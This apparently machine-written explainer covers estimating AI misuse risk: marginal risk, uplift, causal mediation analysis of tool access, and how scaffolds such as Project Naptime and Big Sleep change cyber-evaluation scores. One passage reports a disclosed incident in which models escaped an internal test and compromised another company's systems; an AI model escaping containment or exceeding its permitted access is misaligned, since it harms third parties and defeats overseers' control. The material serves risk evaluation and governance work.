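# Estimating AI misuse risk when tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning change dangerous-capability results

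## What does a dangerous-capability result leave out about misuse risk?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can carry out a harmful task or help a person do so. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own. Most concern cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, describes such tests as an early warning system for capabilities that could enable large-scale harm. Evaluators cannot carry out the harmful act, so they substitute a proxy, a safe task that calls on similar skills. A common proxy in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable practice computer and retrieve hidden text.

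In an invented example, a model receives such a challenge as text alone and fails all ten attempts. The evaluators then let it run commands on a computer and inspect the target program with a debugger, which is software for examining a program while it runs, and it succeeds in seven of ten attempts. A developer deciding on release now has one result that looks reassuring and one that does not, though the model has not been retrained. Neither result is an estimate of harm, but the result with tools is the relevant one wherever users can attach the tools themselves, as they always can with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The result without tools would be a fair guide only if the developer could keep tools away from users.

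### Capability, risk and the baseline

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, treats dangerous capability as a potential. Realised harm also depends on the deployment environment, the user's intent and any filter on the model's output. Misuse risk is the wider quantity. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, defines it as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm, and combines the probability of the harm with its size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, defines risk in the same way. An estimate needs a period as well, since an attack that is improbable this month may be likely within ten years. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests expected deaths or financial damage per year.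 For one kind of attack, the simplest calculation is:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × average harm of a success

In another invented case, 20 groups a year attempt a cyberattack without the model, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs $50 million, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. With the model, the success rate rises to 2%, and the number of attempts rises to 40 because people who lacked the skill now think it worth trying. The expected loss rises to $40 million a year. A capability test helps estimate the success rate but gives no information about the extra 20 attempts, which account for half of the new total.

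Such figures need a threat model, which states who might cause which harm, by what route and with what resources. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls these statements threat profiles and asks developers to write them before training a model. It also asks developers to set out the chain of tasks that leads to the harm. A model may help with only some of those tasks.

If a model raises an attacker's success rate from 1% to 2%, that increase is the model's uplift, and the condition without the model is the baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) sets the baseline at what a determined user could already get from open documents, search engines and ordinary software. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), safety researchers tie the word "uplift" to risk, while people who study human performance use it for any measurable gain. A claim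 of uplift is therefore hard to interpret unless its terms are defined. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the terms to define for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse: the population of users, the information available at baseline, the range of attacks, the scoring criteria and the rule for deciding that an effect is large enough to matter.

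Marginal risk applies the same comparison to harm. It is the risk with the model minus the risk without it, or $30 million a year in the invented case. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, gathers evidence on what the model adds, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers assessed seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete, though not necessarily wrong, because none of the six alone demonstrated an increase in risk.

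The steps help explain why researchers reached opposite conclusions from compatible facts. Some stressed that open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, while others stressed that the same information was already on the internet. The marginal risk of open models also varies with the threat. Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities but considerable for non-consensual sexual images of real people, because users could adapt a model to depict a particular person and defences looked weak.

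The cyber judgement was made in February 2024 and is now dated. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped an internal test, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. That incident is reason enough to redo the assessment, though it does not measure the marginal risk of open-weight models.

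Estimates of marginal risk also depend on the baseline. An analyst can compare open release with no release, or with release through an interface that the developer controls, though Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the controlled interface is safe. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to count existing models among the tools that attackers already have. This is sensible for judging a single release, but a series of models may add a great deal of risk even if each adds little to the one before. A marginal-risk figure is also not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not cover threats that nobody has thought of.

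### What evaluators attach to a model

Tool access, which changed the result in the opening example, is a model's ability to act through other software. For example, a model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can write and run a few lines of Python instead. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* defines an agent as a model connected to tools and designed to act across many steps on its own. An agent asked why a household budget does not add up might open the spreadsheet, test several formulas and correct the faulty one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a scaffold as the additional software around a model that helps it perform a task. In the budget example, the scaffold might keep a list of the formulas already checked and prompt the model to continue until the totals agree.

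Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on new data, which the developer or anyone else with suitable access can do. A publisher, for example, might fine-tune a model on old manuscripts to teach it the house style. The inference budget is the amount of computing a model may use while it works on a task, often counted in tokens, which are small units of text. A model with room for only one guess at a crossword clue may miss an answer it would have found by writing out and checking fifty candidates. Failure under a tight budget could therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that it needed a larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, which covers a study by the institute, makes this point about long cyber tasks, where an agent may use up its tokens before it reaches the limit of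 its ability.

Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's best performance. For example, an evaluator might reword a geometry problem, add a drawing program and allow more attempts. In safety testing, elicitation can involve a set-up that ordinary users never encounter. In tests described in August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave models open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous behaviour. The institute noted that the public does not get the models in that condition. This set-up makes sense for measuring ability, but the result needs adjustment before anyone applies it to the product on sale.

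A capability result describes one configuration, meaning a specified combination of model, tools, scaffold, computing budget, fine-tuning and user. Reports do not always use the same configuration for every hazard. In 2023, Google's testers gave *Gemini* models a command line for capture-the-flag challenges but used questions and answers to examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Differences between those results could therefore reflect the test conditions as well as the hazards. The problem persists in biology, where many widely used tests still consist of short-answer or multiple-choice questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for agents, points out that even general-purpose models do well at biological research tasks once they have suitable tools.

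### Factors in the system, the user and the world

Misuse risks, in the words of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, "are not a function of the model alone". They also reflect the way in which people build models into applications, the motives and resources of malicious actors, and society's defences. That gives a convenient way to sort the intermediate factors, meaning everything between access to a model and a harmful outcome that changes how likely or how large the harm is. They lie on the system's side, on the user's side or in the world. (The sorting is by location. Causal analysis needs a further distinction, between mediators, which change because someone gains access to the model, and moderators, which only change how much the access is worth.)

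On the system's side, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements in capability that do not come from advances in the base model. They distinguish three:

- Inference gain comes from more computing while the model works. Within limits, a smaller model with a larger budget can match a bigger one, which narrows the gap between open-weight models and the best proprietary ones.
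- Systems gain comes from additions after standard training, such as tools, elaborate prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could repair it.
- Asset gain comes from something that the developer and testers do not have, such as classified data, government-held expertise or specialised hardware.

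The gains can combine. For example, a scaffold may give a cyber agent its method for finding vulnerabilities, while a computing budget lets the agent apply that method to many targets. Some gains also spread further than others. Anyone can copy a scaffold once its design is public, but restricted assets stay with the few organisations that hold them. Asset gain is therefore a borderline user factor, because whether it occurs depends on who the user is.

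Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, make an argument about governance and do not measure the three gains against one another. They also report the objection that scaffolds and computing can achieve only what the base model permits, and that the best-known successes, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that more people can reach dangerous results as widely available models become more capable, even if the newest models still perform best. This reply is relevant to misuse risk because the number of people able to attempt an attack enters the calculation directly. It does not show that tools can make up for a weak model, and they concede that most applications built on AI models do not meaningfully advance the frontier.

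In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) divides the user's side of misuse risk into six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, finance and time horizon.

A dangerous-capability result leaves out whether an attacker has the necessary materials and laboratories, and what defences they would face. CSIS describes a case from 2026 in which researchers used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, synthesised and tested nearly 300 of them, and obtained 16 that worked. The models were specially fine-tuned, but the result also took expert researchers, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, without which someone would have had only a list of sequences. Cyber operations have far fewer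 such physical barriers, so a capability result there is closer to a real outcome.

### Why a novice, an expert group and a state need different results

CSIS considers how far each actor is from being able to cause a given harm. A state or a trained expert starts with much of what is needed. AI can supply some of the rest, but an explanation of uranium enrichment doesn't provide centrifuges. The same model might make the harm feasible for a well-equipped laboratory while leaving a novice far from able to cause it.

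A score depends on the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a configuration solves a task in 2% of independent attempts. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.98^*k*, or about 10% for five attempts and 87% for a hundred. Evaluators call these measures pass@5 and pass@100, and Zhang asks which better reflects the money and time an actor can sustain. The actor also needs enough skill to recognise a correct answer among the attempts. In a capture-the-flag challenge, finding the hidden text confirms success, but a novice with a hundred laboratory plans may be unable to tell which would work.

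Developers' safety policies differ in how precisely they describe the malicious actor. Zhang surveyed the twelve developers that had published frontier safety policies by April 2026. Magic, which develops coding models, described an actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and several did not describe the actor at all. An evaluator can design a test to fit Magic's description but would struggle to design one for a "well-resourced" actor. A result that specialists obtained with a carefully built scaffold may overstate what a novice could do and understate what a state could do with classified data and its own laboratories.

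No formula converts dangerous-capability scores directly into estimates of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) rejected a direct mapping as infeasible because the links between capability and harm are too complex, and used expert judgement for the steps between them.

A release decision requires two risk estimates. The first is the risk under the configurations people will actually use, found by multiplying attempts, success rate and harm per success for each kind of user and set-up, then adding the results. In the invented cyberattack case, the 40 yearly attempts might consist of 10 with tools, succeeding 5% of the time, and 30 without, succeeding 1% of the time. At $50 million per success, the expected loss is again $40 million a year. The second is the risk that remains after someone restricts a factor such as tool access. If the developer removed the tools and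 all 40 groups still tried, at 1% each, the expected loss would fall to $20 million. If five of the ten groups that had used the tools found equivalents elsewhere, it would fall only to $30 million.

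## Does tool access pass on the model's effect, or change its size?

In the invented cyberattack case, removing tools from an AI product prevented less harm when attackers could find equivalents elsewhere. The value of such a restriction therefore depends on how people get the tools. Tool access passes on part of the model's effect if the model helps someone obtain a debugger, but if the person already owns one, it changes how much the model helps them. Epidemiologists and statisticians have defined these effects precisely, mostly for medical treatments. Evaluators appear to have no established practice of applying the definitions to misuse, so the debugger example is an illustration.

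### Three roles for the same tool

Suppose a novice who has never owned a debugger asks a model which one to install, sets it up with the model's help and uses it in an attack. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes a mediator as something that the exposure causes and that in turn causes the outcome. Here the exposure is access to the model, the mediator is the debugger, and the outcome is a successful attack.

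A professional security tester, by contrast, already has a debugger, with or without access to the model. For her the debugger is a moderator: the model may help her more than it would help someone without a debugger, because she can check its suggestions against a running program.

A debugger can also be part of the product. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) describes how developers often give a model a calculator, web search or a computer to run programs on, and the model directs their use. Users of such a product get the model and tools together, so the exposure is the whole bundle. An evaluator who tests only the bundle can measure its effect but cannot divide that effect between the model and the debugger. To divide it, the evaluator also needs a version without the debugger, which is a different product that the developer could choose to sell.

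Whether a tool passes on the model's effect or changes its size depends on the user and their circumstances, not on the software. If the developer removes the debugger from the product, a security tester still has her own copy, and a novice can still ask the model how to get one.

### Four success rates

The following rates are invented. They give the probability that an attack succeeds under each combination of model and tools, and the share of people who have tools.

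| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Success without tools | 1% | 2% |
| Success with tools | 4% | 30% |
| Share of people who have tools | 10% | 60% |

In the standard notation, *a* = 1 if a person has access to the model and *a* = 0 if not. Similarly, *m* = 1 if the person has tools and *m* = 0 if not. Y(*a*, *m*) is the outcome if someone set access to *a* and tools to *m*. Each person therefore has four potential outcomes, and an observer sees at most one of them. M(*a*) is the value *m* would take if access were *a* and nobody interfered with the tools. Researchers can rarely learn these quantities for an individual, so they estimate averages over a population.

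Suppose for now that there is no confounding, which means that people with tools differ from people without them in no other way that affects success. The risk without the model is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4%, or 1.3%. With the model it is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 30%, or 18.8%. The difference is the total effect, which is the model's uplift in this population:

total effect = average of Y(1, M(1)) − average of Y(0, M(0)) = 18.8% − 1.3% = 17.5 points

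An analyst finds a controlled direct effect by fixing tool access at the same level for everyone and comparing people with and without the model. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces this comparison to a 1986 publication by Robins, a biostatistician.

controlled direct effect at *m* = average of Y(1, *m*) − average of Y(0, *m*)

If nobody has tools, the effect is 2% − 1%, or 1 point. If everybody has them, it is 30% − 4%, or 26 points. The model has no single direct effect because it interacts with the tools, so the answer depends on the level of tool access the analyst fixes. For the same reason, subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total does not reliably give the effect that runs through tools. Using the direct effect when everybody has tools, the remainder would be 17.5 − 26, or −8.5 points, which would wrongly imply that the model's help in obtaining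 tools makes attacks less likely.

Natural effects avoid this problem. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied how to separate direct from indirect effects, and Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001, set out the natural versions for cases with interaction. In a natural direct effect, nobody imposes a single value on the population. Each person keeps the tools that they would have had without the model:

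natural direct effect = average of Y(1, M(0)) − average of Y(0, M(0)) = 4.8% − 1.3% = 3.5 points

The 4.8% is the risk if people had the model but only 10% of them had tools, or 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%. The natural indirect effect is the further increase when tool ownership rises to the level it reaches with the model:

natural indirect effect = average of Y(1, M(1)) − average of Y(1, M(0)) = 18.8% − 4.8% = 14 points

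The two natural effects add up to 17.5 points, so 80% of the uplift runs through the model's influence on who has tools.

*Mediation Analysis* (VanderWeele, 2016), a guide for public health researchers, uses this version of the indirect effect. Pearl's definition instead measures the effect of the extra tools without the model. Half the population gains tools, which add 3 points without the model, so Pearl's indirect effect is 1.5 points. An analyst could therefore correctly calculate from the same data that tools mediate 80% of the uplift or 9% of it, depending on the definition. The figures differ because some attacks succeed only when the model both supplies the tools and helps to use them.

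### Why removing tools eliminates more than the mediated share

If nobody could have tools, the model's uplift would fall from 17.5 points to 1. That eliminates 94% of the uplift, although tool access mediates only 80% of it. The reason is easier to see in a population of 100 people, if we assume that access to the model never leads anyone to give up tools.

| People | Tools without the model? | Tools with the model? | Success without the model | Success with the model | Extra successes expected |
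|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Yes | 4% | 30% | 2.6 |
| 50 | No | Yes | 1% | 30% | 14.5 |
| 40 | No | No | 1% | 2% | 0.4 |

The mediated share covers only the 50 people who have tools because of the model. If they had the model but not the tools, their success rate would be 2% instead of 30%, a loss of 14 expected successes, or 80% of the uplift. Removing tools from everyone also affects the ten people who would have owned them anyway. The model raises their success rate by 26 points with tools but by only 1 point without them, so removing their tools reduces the uplift by another 2.5 expected successes. This is 14% of the original uplift and explains the gap between 80% and 94%.

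The gap between the mediated share and the eliminated share can be much wider. Suppose that 60% of people own tools whether or not they have the model. The model then has no influence on who owns tools, so the mediated share is zero. The total effect is 18.8% − 2.8%, or 16 points, and removing the tools would still cut it to 1 point, again eliminating 94%. An evaluator who looked only for mediation would conclude that tools did not matter. The gap would disappear if, at the original ownership rates, a person with both model and tools succeeded 5% of the time instead of 30%. The contributions of the model and the tools would then add together, and both shares would be 60%.

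*A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, a paper on epidemiological methods, warns against the same confusion. Its example shows that even if half of an exposure's effect runs through an intermediate variable, blocking that variable would not necessarily prevent half of the cases the exposure causes.

VanderWeele describes a finer division of the total effect into four parts, which covers all of these cases. In the original example:

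- 1 point needs neither tools nor any interaction with them. It is the model's effect on people without tools.
- 2.5 points come from interaction alone, as the model multiplies the success of people who would have had tools anyway.
- 12.5 points need both mediation and interaction, because the model supplies the tools and also makes them more effective.
- 1.5 points come from mediation alone, since tools help a little even without the model.

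Removing tools eliminates everything except the first point. The mediated share of 80% includes both the 12.5 and the 1.5, while Pearl's smaller indirect effect includes only the 1.5.

The effect an evaluator should report depends on the decision it will inform. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. A health authority needs the total effect to judge the drug under patients' existing habits. It needs the controlled direct effects with and without aspirin to decide whether patients should take aspirin during treatment. A manufacturer that plans to change the drug so it no longer causes headaches needs the natural direct effect, since patients would still take aspirin for other reasons.

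A developer faces similar choices. For a release under current conditions, the relevant uplift is 17.5 points. For a rule that kept tools from everyone, it is 1 point. If the developer instead trained the model to refuse all help with obtaining tools, and the refusals worked, 10% of people would still have tools and the uplift would be 3.5 points. The baseline needs care too, because a universal ban would also reduce the risk without the model from 1.3% to 1%. Risk with the model would be 2%, which is 1 point above the new baseline but only 0.7 points above the old one. (These figures assume perfect controls, and real ones leak.)

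### What a laboratory test can and cannot supply

The calculations so far took the rates as given. To estimate the effects from data, an analyst has to rule out other explanations for the differences between groups. VanderWeele lists four assumptions, which for tool access amount to the following:

- The analyst has accounted for everything that influences both access to the model and success.
- The analyst has accounted for everything that influences both tool ownership and success.
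- The analyst has accounted for everything that influences both access to the model and tool ownership.
- Access to the model does not itself change any of the things that influence both tool ownership and success.

Estimating the total effect requires only the assumption about access and success. Estimating a controlled direct effect also requires the assumption about tools and success. The standard estimates of natural effects require all four assumptions.

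Randomly assigning access to the model satisfies the assumptions about access, but not the one about tools and success, because participants still decide for themselves whether to get tools. Robins and Greenland showed that randomising only the exposure (here, access to the model) does not let researchers separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each participant experiences both conditions in turn.

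Evaluators have an advantage over most epidemiologists, who cannot easily dictate what people do between a treatment and its outcome. In a laboratory, an evaluator can decide who gets the model and who gets the debugger, and assign both at random. Pearl notes that an experiment of this kind is enough to estimate controlled direct effects. *Network Mendelian randomization*, a paper on genetic methods for studying mediation, likewise counts it as an attraction of the controlled effect that researchers can estimate it wherever they can manipulate the exposure and the mediator separately. A test with four groups of participants would supply the four success rates in the example, apart from sampling error. (How to design and analyse such a test when there are several factors is a larger subject.)

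Many capability tests supply only half of this. In the capture-the-flag example at the start, the evaluators tested the same model with and without tools, so both results belong in the table's "With the model" column. The difference between them is the effect of tools on a system that already includes the model. It corresponds to the 28 points between 2% and 30%, not to the model's effects of 26 points and 1 point. To measure the model's effects, evaluators must also find out what people achieve without the model, with and without a debugger.

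Even a perfect test with four groups leaves out the bottom row of the table. The evaluator handed out the tools, so the share of participants who had them reflects the design of the experiment and not the habits of attackers. Let *p* be the share of attackers who have tools without the model and *q* the share who have them with it. In this example:

uplift in percentage points = 1 + 28*q* − 3*p*

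With *p* at 10% and *q* at 60%, the uplift is 17.5 points. If tools are scarce and the model hardly helps people obtain them, so that *p* is 1% and *q* is 2%, the uplift is about 1.5 points. If nearly everyone has tools, with *p* at 90% and *q* at 95%, the uplift is 24.9 points. As long as the model does not reduce tool ownership, the same laboratory results are compatible with any uplift from 1 to 29 points.

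To narrow that range, evaluators need evidence about how people get tools. They could assign the model at random and let participants find their own tools over several weeks, which would give values of *p* and *q* for those participants. However, volunteers in a supervised study may behave quite differently from criminals, and may have less money or patience. An evaluator without good evidence about *q* should report the controlled effects of 1 and 26 points separately instead of averaging them with an arbitrary weight.

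The notation also requires "has tools" to mean one specific setup. If the laboratory supplied a professional debugger and a tuned scaffold, while most attackers had a free program they barely understood, 30% would be the success rate for a setup that few of them have.

### When skilled attackers also have the tools

The assumption of no confounding is hard to defend outside the laboratory. Skilled attackers are more likely to own specialist tools, and would succeed more often even without them. Suppose that 100 people have access to a model and half of them are skilled. Skilled people succeed 40% of the time and unskilled people 2%, with or without tools. Of the 50 skilled people, 45 own tools, compared with 5 of the 50 unskilled. Tool owners then succeed about 36% of the time and everyone else about 6%. An analyst who compared the two groups would attribute the 30-point difference to the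 tools and expect a large benefit from restricting them, even though the restriction would not change anyone's success rate.

Randomising access to the model doesn't solve the problem. In another invented trial, half of the participants in each group are skilled. Without the model, only skilled participants obtain tools, and 10% of them succeed. With the model, everyone obtains tools, and 12% of skilled participants and 4% of unskilled ones succeed, or 8% overall. If the analyst compares only people with tools, the model appears to reduce success from 10% to 8%. The comparison is unfair because the group without the model then includes only skilled participants, while half of the other group is unskilled. Suppose the evaluator had given everyone tools, and unskilled participants without the model had still always failed. The success rate would have been 5% without the model and 8% with it,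 a controlled direct effect of 3 percentage points.

VanderWeele reports a reversal of this kind in real data. In a randomised trial, patients who received cognitive behavioural therapy had fewer symptoms of depression three months later. They were also more likely to be taking antidepressants, so researchers wanted to know whether the drugs explained the improvement. In a conventional analysis, antidepressants appeared to make depression worse, probably because the patients who took them were those in the most difficult circumstances, such as bereavement.

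Evaluators can reduce the problem by measuring skill before the test and comparing people of similar skill. They can also calculate how strong an unmeasured trait would have to be to overturn a result. One method that VanderWeele recommends uses two numbers. The first, γ, is the largest ratio by which the trait could change the success rate among people with the model who have the same tools. The second, λ, is the largest ratio between how common any level of the trait is among people with the model and among people without it, again comparing people with the same tools. The trait could exaggerate the direct effect, expressed as a ratio of risks, by at most:

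B = γλ / (γ + λ − 1)

Suppose an analyst had estimated the natural direct effect in the four-rate example from observational data. The risk ratio is 4.8% to 1.3%, or about 3.7. If γ is 3 and λ is 2, then B is 1.5 and the true ratio could be as low as 2.5. γ and λ would both have to reach about 6.8 to explain away the whole direct effect. Skilled and unskilled attackers could easily differ by more than a factor of seven in their success rates, so whether the effect could be explained away would depend on λ, which is harder to judge.

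This method assumes that the model does not change the trait, which is doubtful for skill. A person who spends months asking a model about computer security may become more skilled, and then both find better tools and use them better. Skill is then a mediator as well as a confounder for tools. According to VanderWeele, analysts generally cannot identify the separate natural effects in this case, even if they have measured every variable, unless they add strong assumptions about the form of the relationships. They can still estimate controlled direct effects with specialised methods. The difficulty grows with the time between the exposure and the mediator, so it is likely to be worse for a long campaign than for an afternoon's test.

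*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) applies the same formalism to AI in lending. It examines 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State and attributes about 77% of a 7.9-point racial gap in denials to financial characteristics such as debt and income. The analysis allows for unmeasured causes that affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision, but such causes would bias the regression used to calculate the split, so the 77% figure may be wrong. An evaluator who used the method to study misuse would have the same problem with unmeasured skill.

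### The dispute over natural effects

Some epidemiologists reject natural effects even where the data are good. They object to Y(1, M(0)), the outcome for a person who has the model but only the tools they would have had without it. This outcome combines two incompatible histories, since nobody can both have and lack the model. To estimate its average, analysts usually assume that, among people with the same measured characteristics, the tools a person would own without the model are unrelated to how well they would do with it. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, stress that no data can test this assumption, called cross-world independence, because it relates what would happen with the model to what would happen without it.

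Naimi and colleagues also raise a practical objection. Women on hormone replacement therapy get more mammograms than other women, and the extra screening detects more breast cancers. A government can offer every woman a mammogram, but it can't give each untreated woman the screening she would have had on the therapy. They conclude that public health researchers may do better to estimate controlled direct effects.

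Pearl answers the practical complaint with his example of the headache-free drug, since a manufacturer really can remove a side effect. Similarly, a developer can try to stop its model from helping people obtain tools. Naimi and colleagues respond that any concrete account of such a change introduces another variable, which somebody sets to a fixed value. For the developer, that variable would be whether the model answers requests for help with tools. This response seems right, and it is useful to evaluators because they can build a version that refuses those requests, give it to one group at random and observe how many people obtain tools and succeed, without having to imagine anyone in two worlds. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) similarly argues that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if researchers explain how they could carry out the intervention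 in practice.

Interventional effects offer a more general way to avoid the cross-world assumption. The analyst assigns tools by lottery, at the rate found among people without the model, rather than giving each person the tools they would have had without it. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* uses such a random draw to define the interventional direct effect, which compares people with and without the exposure under the same draw. The indirect effect compares draws at two different rates, which in the example are lotteries that give tools to 10% and 60% of people. The direct effect is still 3.5 points and the indirect effect is still 14.

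Analysts can identify interventional effects even when the exposure changes something that influences both the mediator and the outcome, as when a model makes its users more skilled, but they still have to measure that skill. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?*, a study of Korean households, used interventional effects without data on disease severity, a probable confounder. It acknowledges that the method keeps the quantity well defined but does not adjust for unmeasured confounders.

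The lottery also changes which risk is measured, because real attackers do not get tools at random. Suppose that the ten people in a hundred who would own tools anyway are experts, who succeed 60% of the time with both model and tools. The other 90 average just under 27% with both, so the overall rate is still 30%. With the model alone, everyone succeeds 2% of the time. The risk with the model is then 7.8% if only the experts have tools, but 4.8% if ten people chosen at random have them instead. A separate lottery for each skill level would remove this discrepancy, provided that the evaluator could recognise the experts.

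Tool access also allows a simpler remedy that many medical studies lack. Evaluators can record which tools each participant owns before anyone receives the model. If ownership would not otherwise have changed during the test, that record shows which tools each person would have had without the model. Pearl proved that researchers can identify the natural direct effect by experiment when they have background information that makes the cross-world independence true, and a complete record of this kind would qualify. Evaluators could then assign the model at random and restrict every participant to the tools they brought. Stable ownership is plausible for a test that lasts a day, but over a year some participants would have bought or learned to use new tools without any help from a model, and the record would not cover those changes.

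## How much do tools, scaffolds and computing budgets change the results?

The success rates in the debugger example were invented. Real experiments on tools, scaffolds and budgets rarely measure uplift, but they show how much the set-up can change a score. Sometimes the change is large enough to reverse a conclusion about what the model can do.

### Project Naptime and the 20-fold gain

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that included finding and exploiting memory errors in small programs. Meta's researchers concluded that language models did poorly and were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence in their present state. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, thought the test's rules were unrealistically hard. Meta had given each model a program's source code and asked for one string of input that would break it. The model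 could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss.

Glazunov and Brand's framework, Project Naptime, let a model reason at length and work on each problem in up to 16 steps. It also supplied four tools:

- a code browser, for looking up parts of the program and the places that refer to them
- a Python interpreter, for calculations and for building precise inputs
- a debugger
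- a reporter, for submitting a solution, which the system then checked automatically, usually by seeing whether the program crashed.

Naptime could make 10 or 20 separate attempts at each problem and count the best one.

The reported gain of "up to 20x" comes from GPT-4 Turbo's results on the buffer overflow tests, where the model has to exploit a program that writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. Meta reported a score of 0.05 out of 1, and Naptime reached 1.00. However, Meta's figure came from one attempt, while Naptime's came from ten or more. Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's original prompt with more attempts, which allows a fairer comparison.

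| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow tests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, rerun by Google | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When both setups get one attempt, the score rises about 35-fold, and when both get 20 attempts, it rises fivefold. Ratios vary this much when the starting score is close to zero, so the differences of 69 and 80 percentage points are more informative. None of these figures shows that the model became 20 times as capable or that an attacker could do 20 times as much damage. They also don't show which change raised the scores, because Naptime changed the reasoning, tools, feedback and number of steps together.

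In the other category, advanced memory corruption, the model has to make a program crash. The best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but some of the improvement came from the test itself. Glazunov and Brand added software that detects memory errors more reliably, which doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt from 0.16 to 0.32. They then noticed that many of the programs had an easy way to crash that Meta had not intended. Removing it cut GPT-4 Turbo's score in Naptime from 0.76 to 0.55. With Meta's prompt, the same error detector and the same 20 attempts, the model scored 0.32, so the whole Naptime package raised the score by 23 points. With a single attempt, it raised the score by only 6 points, from 0.26 to 0.32.

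Weaker models gained less from the tools. On the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 in 20 attempts with Meta's prompt and 0.21 in Naptime. On the corrected memory tests, its single-attempt score fell from 0.22 to 0.19 with the tools. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit. It has to request the right code, write a valid script, run the program and report the result, and a small model is likely to get one of these steps wrong.

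But a weak model can also do badly in a good scaffold because the prompt lacks a simple instruction. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini models, scored 0.26 on the buffer overflow tests in 20 attempts. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to the prompt telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability, its score rose to 0.72. That was well above the stronger GPT-4 Turbo's 0.20 with Meta's prompt, though still below GPT-4 Turbo's perfect score in Naptime. An evaluator who tested Flash only with the first prompt would have badly underestimated its ability.

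### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Every challenge in these tests contained a flaw that the model could reach by typing input at the command line, but much of real security research is deciding where to look in a large system. Glazunov and Brand thought that such tools still needed to improve substantially before they could meaningfully affect researchers' daily work.

A few months later Naptime had become Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Big Sleep had discovered an exploitable zero-day memory flaw in the widely used database engine SQLite, whose developers fixed it the day they received the report. SC Media describes the method as variant analysis, which starts from a known flaw and looks for similar ones. This is a narrower task than searching a program with no lead.

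The discovery did not come from a controlled comparison. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*, Google's researchers failed to find the same flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of varied inputs until something breaks. But Hasnain's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* quotes the team as saying that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective. Even the team that built the system was therefore unsure how much the model added.

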